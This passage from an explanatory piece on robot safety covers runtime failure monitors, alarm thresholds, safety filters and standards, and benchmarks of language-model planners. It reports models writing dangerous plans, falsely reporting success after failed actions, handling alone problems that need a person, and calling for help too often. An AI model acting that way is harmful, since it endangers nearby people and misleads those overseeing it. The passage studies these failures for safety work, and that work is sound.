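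Reports differ on who or what controlled the kick. Lim describes such events as shows of programmed moves and adds that these robots are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them. RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists remote operation among the systems that may have been involved, but says the exact cause was not established.

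The difference matters because it changes which step failed. If the kick was part of a fixed routine, it followed the same sequence as the death in the factory cell. The routine required an empty space, a child entered it, and the robot kicked anyway. If a person was steering the robot, that person was supposed to provide the feedback and may have noticed the boy too late. Both accounts could be partly right, since an operator might have pressed a button that started a programmed kick and then had no way to stop the leg in time.

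The AI Incident Database also reports that the robot was performing near children without clear barriers. A barrier would have protected the boy whether the kick was programmed or caused by an operator's mistake.

### What the accident counts measure

These cases show how an error can lead to harm, but not how often it does. People report accidents because someone was hurt or something expensive broke. When a robot keeps acting on a false assumption and drops a part, the mistake rarely appears in public records. Anyone who studied only the reported cases would greatly overestimate how often uncorrected errors cause injury.

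Systematic reviews cover many more accidents, but most count injuries without measuring how much time people spent near robots. Layne found 19 deaths in the United States in the first 13 years of the study and 22 in the second 13. Annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, but those figures are worldwide, so dividing the American deaths by them wouldn't give a meaningful rate. The number of deaths might have stayed nearly constant because each robot became less dangerous, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

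Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 injury claims. The annual number of claims fell by 51% over the period, which they think may partly reflect better safety standards. They don't report how many robots Ohio had or how many hours people worked beside them, so the fall in claims doesn't show how much the risk changed.

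About 85% of the claims were for minor injuries that required only medical care or at most seven days off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the total cost, so an average over all claims would hide the few most serious accidents.

The Ohio figures also include many injuries that had nothing to do with a robot acting on a false assumption. Overexertion, such as from lifting parts, caused 21% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips caused another 11%. The robot had no power at the time in 19% of all claims. Suresh and colleagues classified only 3.2% of the claims as involving autonomous or automatic robots, but they couldn't determine the type of interaction in another 21%. None of these categories separates robots that repeat fixed movements from robots that change their actions when a person approaches.

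*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed 77 accidents from OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the main injuries were finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly involved leg and foot fractures. The study calls for more structured and detailed accident reports. To show whether an uncorrected error led to an injury, a report would have to include what the robot's sensors registered beforehand and whether the robot could still have changed its movement.

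Even complete accident reports wouldn't give the probability that an uncorrected error leads to harm, because they leave out errors that did no damage. The Opportunity rover's team had something close to the missing records, since its reports included slip measurements from uneventful drives. On sol 601, the rover drove 34 m with no more than 2.5% slip. On its next drive, two sols later, it measured 44.5% slip and stopped.

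## Detecting errors and stopping in time

The Opportunity rover could drive five metres between slip checks because the sand stayed where it was. A robot near people has much less time. If it moves at 1 m/s and acts for 0.5 to 1 second before using a new observation, it travels 0.5 to 1 m in that time. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.8 to 1.6 m, so the gap between them can shrink by 1.3 to 2.6 m before the robot can react.

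That is the worst case, in which the person appears just after the robot has looked. The robot also needs time to process the image and brake. Let v be the robot's speed, w the person's speed, T the time between looks, τ the computing time and b the robot's deceleration. Before the robot comes to rest, the gap can shrink by

(v + w)(T + τ) + v²/(2b) + wv/b.

The second term is the robot's braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks while it brakes. With a computing time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot needs these distances:

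| What can stop the robot | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| A policy that looks once per second | 3.9 m |
| A policy that looks every half second | 2.6 m |
| A separate sensor that can stop it at any time | 1.3 m |

The separate sensor needs no information about the task, so the plan can stay open loop while a fast safety loop protects against accidents. But a sensor that detects people won't detect a cup on the floor. To catch errors in the task itself, the robot needs an execution monitor, which checks whether the task is going as planned and can halt the robot or trigger a new plan.

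### Fixed limits

The simplest monitors, such as the tilt, suspension and motor-current checks on Spirit and Opportunity, compare a sensor reading with a limit. The checks ran eight times a second, so the rovers moved only about 6 mm between checks even at top speed. Biesiadecki and colleagues explain that the tilt check used unfiltered readings and stopped the rover only if a minimum number of consecutive readings were over the limit.

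Waiting for several readings over the limit before stopping prevents many needless stops. If noise alone puts 1% of readings over the limit, a rover that stops at the first one will stop about every 12 seconds. If it waits for three in a row, and the noise in each reading is independent, it will stop needlessly about once in 35 hours. Waiting delays the stop by only a quarter of a second.

Robot arms can use similar limits on force or joint torque to stop after hitting something. A fixed limit works only if the error changes the measured quantity enough to cross the limit. Opportunity's wheel slip did not trigger the rover's limits, and a 300-gram cup that slips from a gripper changes the load by only 3 newtons.

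### Checking whether a step worked

A monitor can also test whether each step's preconditions hold and whether the step had its intended effect. Shakey's executor did this using facts from a stored model of the world. In a kitchen, a camera and a language model that accepts images can supply the facts, but the language model may get them wrong.

*Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes KnowLoop, an early system for detecting failures. GPT-4 planned tasks such as putting a smartphone in a drawer. After each step, a second model used an image to check whether the robot had reached the expected state. If that model's uncertainty was too high, the robot asked a person.

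Zheng and colleagues measured uncertainty by the probability the model gave its answer, the entropy of its possible answers, and the confidence it stated in words. On 142 examples, about half of them failures, the first two predicted more accurately than the third whether the answer was right. On a physical arm, open-loop plans succeeded 70–80% of the time when nobody interfered, but never when people moved the objects or got in the way. When KnowLoop detected a failure, it repeated all the steps from the beginning, so it suits only tasks whose steps the robot can repeat.

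Later systems reduced the delay caused by calling a large model. *RAFAIL* (2026), for example, uses a vision-language model only before the task, to mark progress and the important relationships between objects in successful demonstrations. During the task, the detector monitors those relationships without calling the model. For the kitchen robot, these relationships might be "cup in gripper" and then "cup beside kettle".

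A check can also pass when the step has failed. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies these false successes in simulation and notes that developers often use the robot's own success check to label training data, so a failed run can become an example for the next policy to imitate.

Camera position can affect whether a failure is visible. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tested one detector on simulated needle pickups, with 20 runs for each kind of failure. With a fixed camera, the detector caught 12 dropped needles and none of the insecure grasps. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught all 20 dropped needles and 18 insecure grasps. Neither version raised a false alarm in 20 normal runs.

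### Monitoring the policy itself

A learned policy can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand, so some detectors look for signs of failure in the policy's predictions. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a monitor called Sentinel, which compares successive action chunks. If a policy predicts 15 actions and the robot executes six, the next chunk overlaps with the nine the robot discarded. When a run is going well, the old and new predictions for the same moment usually agree.

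A good policy may still switch between two valid options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, so Sentinel samples many predictions each time, measures how far consecutive sets differ, and adds up the differences over the run. This catches erratic behaviour but often misses a policy that consistently does the wrong thing. In tests where most failures were of this consistent kind, the comparison caught 44% of failures. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress, and together the two methods caught 93%. The model took an average of 14 seconds to reply, so Agia and colleagues use it only for failures that don't need an immediate response.

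*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the computation needed to compare the overlapping parts of successive chunks by using one prediction each time instead of many. It also measures how far the policy's internal signals are from those produced by its training data. The two checks add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction, but they can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. The comparison also can't be made if the robot executes every chunk to the end, because successive chunks then don't overlap.

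Unfamiliar internal signals or images don't always mean failure. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box in a box-closing task, three detectors based on similarity to familiar observations raised an alarm in every successful run. To avoid such false alarms, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) checks for unfamiliar observations together with uncertain actions.

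Another approach is to detect failure from the policy's internal signals. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on these signals from successful and failed runs of several tasks. In simulation, when given one failed and one successful run of a task it hadn't trained on, the network gave the failed run the higher failure score about 78% of the time. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports separating failed runs from successful ones better than SAFE on a physical robot, but its results were weaker when the failure occupied only a small part of the image.

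*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) also tries to explain the alarm. Its method, MIND, breaks the policy's internal signals into features and names a feature only if it reliably coincides with something observable, such as the gripper being near a bowl. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports that the policy is closing the gripper too early. These explanations are much less reliable than the alarms. For one policy, they identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

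Detectors that read the policy's signals get new data only when the policy runs. If it runs every half second, they can't respond to a slipping cup until the next run. *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of planned actions before the robot executes them, so it could stop a bad chunk of actions before it starts.

### Setting the alarm threshold

These detectors produce a score, and the designer has to choose how high it can go before the robot raises an alarm. Many use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from runs known to have succeeded. A simple version works like this:

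1. Record n successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate δ.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the threshold.

If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the highest scores of the earlier runs. It therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most δ. With 19 runs and δ = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. Agia and colleagues had ten successful runs for their physical robot, which is too few for a 5% guarantee, because even using the highest of ten scores as the threshold only limits the probability to 1/11, or about 9%.

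A fixed threshold can be too strict during a difficult grasp and too lenient while the robot carries an object. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a threshold that changes during the task. At time t, the threshold is μₜ + hₜ, where μₜ is the average score of successful runs and hₜ is a margin set using conformal prediction. SAFE uses the same kind of threshold.

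FAIL-Detect, a failure detector from Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs. Its best balanced accuracy in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged.

The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The false-alarm rate also applies to each run, so a robot that completes 200 runs a day at a 5% rate may stop needlessly ten times a day.

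The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. When Xu and colleagues crumpled a towel or changed its colour, some detectors flagged nearly all the successful runs as failures. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a detector similar to SAFE to a 5% false-alarm rate, but measured a rate of 26.5% on other tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) changes how SAFE is trained and calibrated to make its alarms more reliable under new conditions.

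### Detection rates and delays

The published results use different tasks and measure time differently, so they don't give a ranking:

| Detector and test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | When the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, pushing a chair with a physical robot (Agia and colleagues) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds into the run on average |
| MIND, four simulated tasks (Ahmed and colleagues) | 99% | 3% | Median of 10 steps after the failure began |
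| MIND, putting a pot and lid on a physical stove (Ahmed and colleagues) | 8 of 11 | 1 in total | Median of 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
| Monitor for lack of movement, altered simulated tasks (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | 88% | 7% | Step 133 of 220 on average |

Sentinel's detection time is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how long the robot had been failing. At 20 actions a second, MIND's ten steps would take half a second. That may be soon enough to stop a robot before it pours water with no cup in place, but the distance between a person and a robot can shrink by 1.3 m in that time.

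MIND's weaker results on the physical robot may be partly due to short recordings. The operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, so the detector had few examples of failure to learn from. In a cup-stacking task, the detector caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first.

High scores can also come from a simple clue in the test, such as how long a run lasts. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, every failed run continued to the 220-step limit, so a detector that only counted steps could separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly. When they tested the lack-of-movement monitor on only the early part of each run, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a timer that raised an alarm once a run lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The timer raised its alarm 49 to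 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of 100 runs, and its detector catches all five but also flags 10% of the successful runs. The operator will get about 15 alarms, and about ten of them will be false.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm helps only if the robot can still do something useful. To test this, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of simulated runs at regular points and restarted each run from those points several times. In some restarts the policy continued, while in others the arm first paused, put down and released anything it seemed to be holding, and drew back. They called a point recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%.

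For one policy under altered conditions, 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which the policy could recover by continuing. That rose to 33 when the arm first carried out the recovery routine. But the routine can also make recovery less likely. In another test, with strong disturbances to the arm's movements, it reduced the number of runs with a recoverable point from 51 to 41 of 87.

Many alarms came too late. In the 14 runs that the policy could have rescued by continuing, recovery was possible until a median of step 44, but the movement monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. The monitors' timing only partly explains this, because the chance of recovery often disappeared so early that alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

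Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop a run and start again. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the monitor detects, S the average cost saved by stopping a detected failure early, and E the extra cost of a false alarm. Stopping pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = p/(1 − p) × dS/E.

The calculation uses a cost of 1 for a reset and 0.1 for the time of a typical successful run. For the movement monitor, p was 13.7%, d was 87.9%, S was about 0.09 and E was about 1.24, so the limit on false alarms was 1%. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7%, so using it had a higher total cost than never stopping. Even for a detector that caught every failure immediately, the limit would be only 2–3.3% with the two main policies.

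The calculation includes time and resets but not damage. If every failure that ran to the end also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the movement monitor's false-alarm limit would rise to about 11%, making its actual rate of 7% acceptable. A robot handling hot water near people should therefore stop more readily than one stacking blocks in an empty room.

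### Overriding an unsafe command

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only if it would be unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh(x),

where dh/dt is how fast h would change under that command, and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h must fall more slowly, and at the boundary it can't fall at all. If the policy's command breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

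For example, let h be the distance to a person minus 0.5 m, and let γ be 2 per second. If the person stands still 1 m away, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 0.75 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m the robot must stop. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes 2h − 1.6. The robot must stop when the person is 1.3 m away and back off if the person comes closer.

The filter keeps h from becoming negative only if the robot starts in a safe state and always has a permitted command available. A robot with a wall behind it may not have one. The model also has to include braking limits, because motors can't change speed instantly. If the filter receives a wrong distance, it enforces the wrong limit.

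The ISO 10218 standards for industrial robots, revised in 2025, include a related method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to stay at least this far from a person:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot stops, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm reaching past the sensor's detection zone, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it uses 1.6 m/s. For the robot in the opening example, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, S_h, S_r and S_s are 0.96, 0.10 and 0.25 m. They add up to the 1.3 m in the table, which doesn't include C, Z_d or Z_r.

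A slower robot covers less ground before it stops, and it stops sooner, so the person has less time to walk toward it. At 0.5 m/s, the same robot needs about 0.7 m of clearance instead of 1.3 m.

A factory arm can repeat a fixed path in open loop all day while responding in closed loop to a laser scanner that measures the distance to anyone nearby.

Safety functions of this kind must meet strict reliability requirements. A common level, performance level d, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That rate covers faults in the safety system, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of robot failures a learned detector misses. But learned detectors have no similar guarantee yet, and Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on theirs alone around people.

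### Stop, retreat, replan or ask

After an alarm, the best response depends on what the robot is doing. If the kitchen robot freezes while pouring, the kettle stays tilted and the water keeps running, so the robot has to turn the kettle upright before it stops. An arm that has trapped someone's hand may have to release it or back away, because holding its position keeps pressing on the hand.

Machine-safety standards distinguish three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brakes the machine but keeps the power on so it can hold its position. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial teams should define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses permission to continue.

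Replanning makes sense when a cup has rolled across the floor, if the robot can see where it is. Retreating can help after a failed grasp if the way back is clear. Asking a person makes sense when the robot can't tell whether a step has worked, but the robot needs a safe state to wait in. The Mars rovers had one almost everywhere they drove. Biesiadecki and colleagues write that the rovers could stand on slopes of up to 45 degrees without tipping over, so a rover that stopped could usually wait for instructions from Earth.

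### Robots that fall when they stop

A two-legged humanoid usually needs power to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power, a robot 1.7 m tall can fall on someone standing up to about 1.7 m away. It would be safer for the robot to step into a stable position and kneel or sit before switching off, but that takes time and requires working balance control, which may be the part that has failed.

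In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

China has published its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026), an article based on an interview with one of the lead drafters, reports a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Humanoids must update their joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and recalculate their whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds.

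Fast updates help a robot keep its balance, but they don't enable it to detect a child within reach. The speed figure is for walking, and a kicking foot can move much faster. For a martial-arts show to be safe without a barrier, the robot would have to detect anyone approaching and stop a kick in time without falling over.

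## Dangers that feedback does not remove

A robot that detects everyone nearby and always stops in time can still put a knife down where a child can reach it. If the plan was to leave the knife on the table and the robot did so, it will detect no error, and nothing will trigger replanning. Even when replanning is triggered, it can spoil a correct plan, and it often stops an error from growing without shrinking it.

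### Plans that work and still cause harm

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models for mistakes of this kind. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer would complete the task, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

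The test, called DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks. Zhang and colleagues started from collections of household tasks, a database of social norms, and American hospital records of injuries involving consumer products. They then built the tasks in four stages:

1. A language model turned each entry into a job for a robot, with a danger and a safe alternative.
2. The model wrote a program that defines the objects, the actions, the goal and the exact conditions under which an action is dangerous.
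3. Software checked that the task had both a safe and an unsafe solution, and a separate model query checked that the danger was realistic. After a failed check, the model could revise the program up to five times.
4. People reviewed the 18,219 tasks that passed and rejected about a third of them.

Each program keeps a count of dangers. Putting the knife on the table raises the count only if a child is near the table. The model under test is told that a child is near the table and what each action does, but it has to work out the danger itself. Since a program does the counting, the same plan always gets the same verdict.

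Feasibility, F, is the share of tasks for which the model's plan reaches the goal, safely or not. Safety, S, is the share for which the plan reaches the goal with a danger count of zero. Safety precision is S/F, the share of working plans that are also safe. Five models had a feasibility above 90%:

| Model | Feasibility | Safety precision | Tasks with a working but dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
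| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek were almost equally good at reaching the goal, but DeepSeek wrote more than twice as many dangerous plans. A developer who measured only task success would have missed this difference in safety.

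These results come from 1,044 tasks that Zhang and colleagues selected because seven models had difficulty with them. The results therefore overstate how often a planner would write a dangerous plan for an ordinary task, and the differences between models are more informative than the rates.

A weak planner can look unsafe simply because its plans don't work. To separate the two abilities, Zhang and colleagues also measured safety intention, SI. For this measure, the checking program makes every action possible, even where the plan forgot a necessary step, and records whether the plan would trigger a danger. Across all 23 models, safety was close to the product of the other two measures:

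S ≈ F × SI.

Among the 18 open models, which range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to feasibility but only 4.5 to safety intention. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked, and for the same reason they also wrote more plans that would cause harm. Llama 3.1 produced a working but dangerous plan for 2.8% of the tasks with 8 billion parameters and for 30.9% with 405 billion, even though the larger version's safety intention was slightly higher.

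Models were worse at recognising social dangers, such as a breach of privacy or a delivery robot interrupting a church service, than physical ones. GPT-5 planned safely in 87% of the tasks with physical dangers and 64% of those with social dangers. Irrelevant actions, which are common in real kitchens, also made plans less safe. When Zhang and colleagues added them to 50 task descriptions, GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, still reached the goal almost every time, but its safety fell by 23 points.

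### The step that planners leave out

In DESPITE, the safe plan is typically one action longer than the dangerous one, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will tend to skip the precaution. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, found the same weakness when they sorted planning errors by type. They gave 13 models about 400 harmless requests with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich still in flammable wrapping. The right response is to accept the request and remove the wrapping first.

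All the models accepted all the requests, but the best, OpenAI's o1, wrote a complete and safe plan for only 44.75% of them. Plans that left out a necessary step accounted for 34 of the remaining 55.25 percentage points for o1, and 33.25 of 58.25 for GPT-4o. Steps in the wrong order were rare, accounting for 0 and 1.5 points respectively.

In this test, the simulator requires the wrapping to be removed before toasting, so a plan that skips that step fails. A real toaster would heat the sandwich with its wrapping on. Software that checks an action's preconditions before the robot moves could catch the omission, but only if an engineer had thought of wrapping when writing the conditions for using a toaster.

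### Hazards that appear during the task

Some hazards aren't visible when the agent makes its first plan. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents that receive new images after every step deal with such hazards when they appear. In one of its 161 simulated household tasks, the agent has to put an apple on a plate, but it can see that the plate is dirty only after opening the cabinet.

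Some precautions, like wiping the dirty plate, have to come before the risky action, and others, like turning off the stove, have to come after it. If the agent puts the apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, the final scene looks fine even though the apple has touched the dirt. The simulator therefore checks each safety condition at the moment it applies.

GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It took 81.5% of the precautions needed after an action but only 16.7% of those needed before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out many of the later precautions from its list of past actions. If it turned on a stove, for example, it needs to turn it off. The earlier precautions depend more on what the agent recognises in the current image.

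Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, ran newer models on the same benchmark. Better models completed more tasks in some cases, but without extra prompting they were no safer:

| Model and prompt | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general safety reminder (Lu and colleagues) | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasons about risks before planning (Lu and colleagues) | 53.8% | 33.8% |
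| GPT-4o, receives the exact safety conditions (Lu and colleagues) | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2, standard prompt (Sima and colleagues) | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasons about risks at every step (Sima and colleagues) | 74.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard prompt (Sima and colleagues) | 88.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasons about risks at every step (Sima and colleagues) | 82.0% | 46.0% |

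In the third row, with the safety conditions in its prompt, GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks safely using the same images and actions. It could carry out the precautions but usually didn't identify that they were needed.

Sima and colleagues built a system that supplies some of this knowledge. It keeps a record of safety-relevant facts, such as a running tap, and compares them with the agent's next intended action. When the two match a stored rule, the system adds advice to the prompt. With this advice, GPT-4o completed 66.2% of tasks safely, about the same as when it received the exact conditions. Someone had to supply the general safety principles behind the rules, so the result doesn't show that the system would recognise a kind of hazard nobody had listed.

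Memory was important too. In tests with a smaller model, Sima and colleagues rebuilt the record after each image instead of updating it. The share of precautions taken after risky actions fell from 89% to 72%, partly because the agent lost track of a running tap once it was out of view. The agent could also take precautions too soon. Early versions of the advice led it to turn off a tap before the cup was full.

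### Objects that make an ordinary action dangerous

Picking up a tray is normally harmless, but not if a vase is standing on it. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in simulated homes where the danger came from one object supporting, containing or standing close to another. The agents received a new view before choosing each action. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks, and 40% safely. It completed 93% of comparison tasks without such relations, and 65% safely.

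Yang and colleagues conclude that relations between objects cause many of the failures. However, some of their comparison tasks, which lacked these relations, were dangerous for other reasons. In the set matched to the container tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 86% of tasks but only 3% safely, compared with 34% safely when the relations were present. The evidence is clearer for tasks in which one object supports or stands near another, because nearly every model did much better without the relation.

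An agent that recognises a hazard still has to choose the right response. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on short sequences of images from AI-generated videos of robots at work. At the last image, the model had to choose whether to carry on, carry on with precautions, ask a question, refuse, fix the problem alone or call a person. It also had to identify the risk and propose a suitable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 got all three right in 61.5% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 57.2%.

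Claude Opus 5.5 called a person for 22% of the problems that the robot could have repaired alone. When a person was needed, it tried to repair the problem alone in 6% of cases and simply carried on in 4%. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, tried to handle the problem alone in 85% of the cases where a person was needed.

Training can replace one mistake with another. Cui and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 40,000 safety examples, and the share of completely correct decisions rose from 13% to 27%. The model no longer attempted repairs that required a person, but it called for help in 56% of the cases it could have handled itself, up from 7%. If a household robot asks for help that often, its owner may start approving requests without looking.

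The test measures single decisions about generated images, so it can't show how an agent's own earlier actions would affect the outcome. But models from late 2026 still made many mistakes even when given the relevant history.

### A robotaxi that misread a collision

Feedback can cause harm directly if the agent misinterprets what has happened. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

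The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published their findings in January 2024. The investigators concluded that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor one, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs after the impact, but the software didn't recognise or track them as part of a person.

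The taxi had already stopped, so it would have done less harm by following a fixed rule to stay put after any collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in similar cases. It estimated that the old software could have caused another such crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test cars can drive for a long time without making a mistake that rare.

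How sure the software should be before it moves the car depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times worse than blocking a lane. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in 10,000. Software that picks the most likely type of collision and treats it as certain can't account for this difference in harm.

### Reports of success after a failure

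Robots that use a vision-language model to check their own work can misjudge whether they succeeded. In *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), 13 models judged recordings of 2,197 attempts by robot arms, collected from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would give 50%. The models did well when they could judge success from which object had moved, but poorly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 60% on a set of precise assembly tasks.

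When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to report success. On a set of 30 recordings that were all failures, Gemini 3 Flash identified 40% as failures and labelled the rest successes. In a second run with more deterministic settings, it identified 57% as failures, so the exact rate is uncertain. Longer reasoning didn't correct the bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning.

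*Guardian* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to detect robot failures. On test sets where the kind of failure was known, it recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones, so it reported success after about a quarter of failures. It caught 96% of attempts where the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. It did worse on FailBench, which has a wider range of recordings. Its balanced accuracy there was 63%, lower than that of several general-purpose models.

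A false report is most harmful in a long task, because the robot goes on to the next step. Suppose each of 20 steps fails 5% of the time, and the checker has the rates that *Guardian* achieved on its own tests. In each step, the robot continues after an undetected failure with a probability of 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012. Even if it repairs every failure that the checker catches, it continues past at least one failure in

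1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 21%

of runs. It also repeats an average of 1.7 steps that had worked, because the checker mistakes 9% of successes for failures. If the checker missed 60% of failures, as Gemini 3 Flash did on the set of 30, the 21% would rise to 46%.

Asking the same model again may not help, since a peg hidden in one image will be hidden in the next. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the images to the relevant area, which raised the best model's balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%. A majority vote among the three best models gained about as much but took roughly three times the computation. Neither method adds information about contact. Four of the 14 sources had recorded force or sound, but the models didn't receive those recordings. A force sensor might show immediately that a peg had stopped short.

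False successes can also end up in the training data for later policies. In the simulations from *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, 238 of 500 object transfers and 159 of 500 insertions flagged as successful had failed.

An agent that reads signs, labels or screens while it works can be misled by them. A robot that follows a fixed plan is less exposed to this danger because nothing it reads along the way can change its actions.

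### Corrections that arrive too late

Even a correct plan and a perfect sensor can produce growing errors if the robot acts on old measurements. Let e(t) be the distance in centimetres between the gripper and its target at step t. At each step, the robot tries to remove the whole error, but its latest image is d steps old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − e(t−d).

Suppose a bump moves the gripper 1 cm off target at step 0, and there was no error before that. The delay alone determines what happens next:

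| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay of one step | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Delay of two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without a delay, the robot removes the error in one step. If there is a delay of one step, it removes the error at step 2, but the next image it uses still shows the gripper 1 cm off. The robot corrects the same error again, which leaves the gripper 1 cm off on the other side. This oscillation repeats every six steps and does not shrink.

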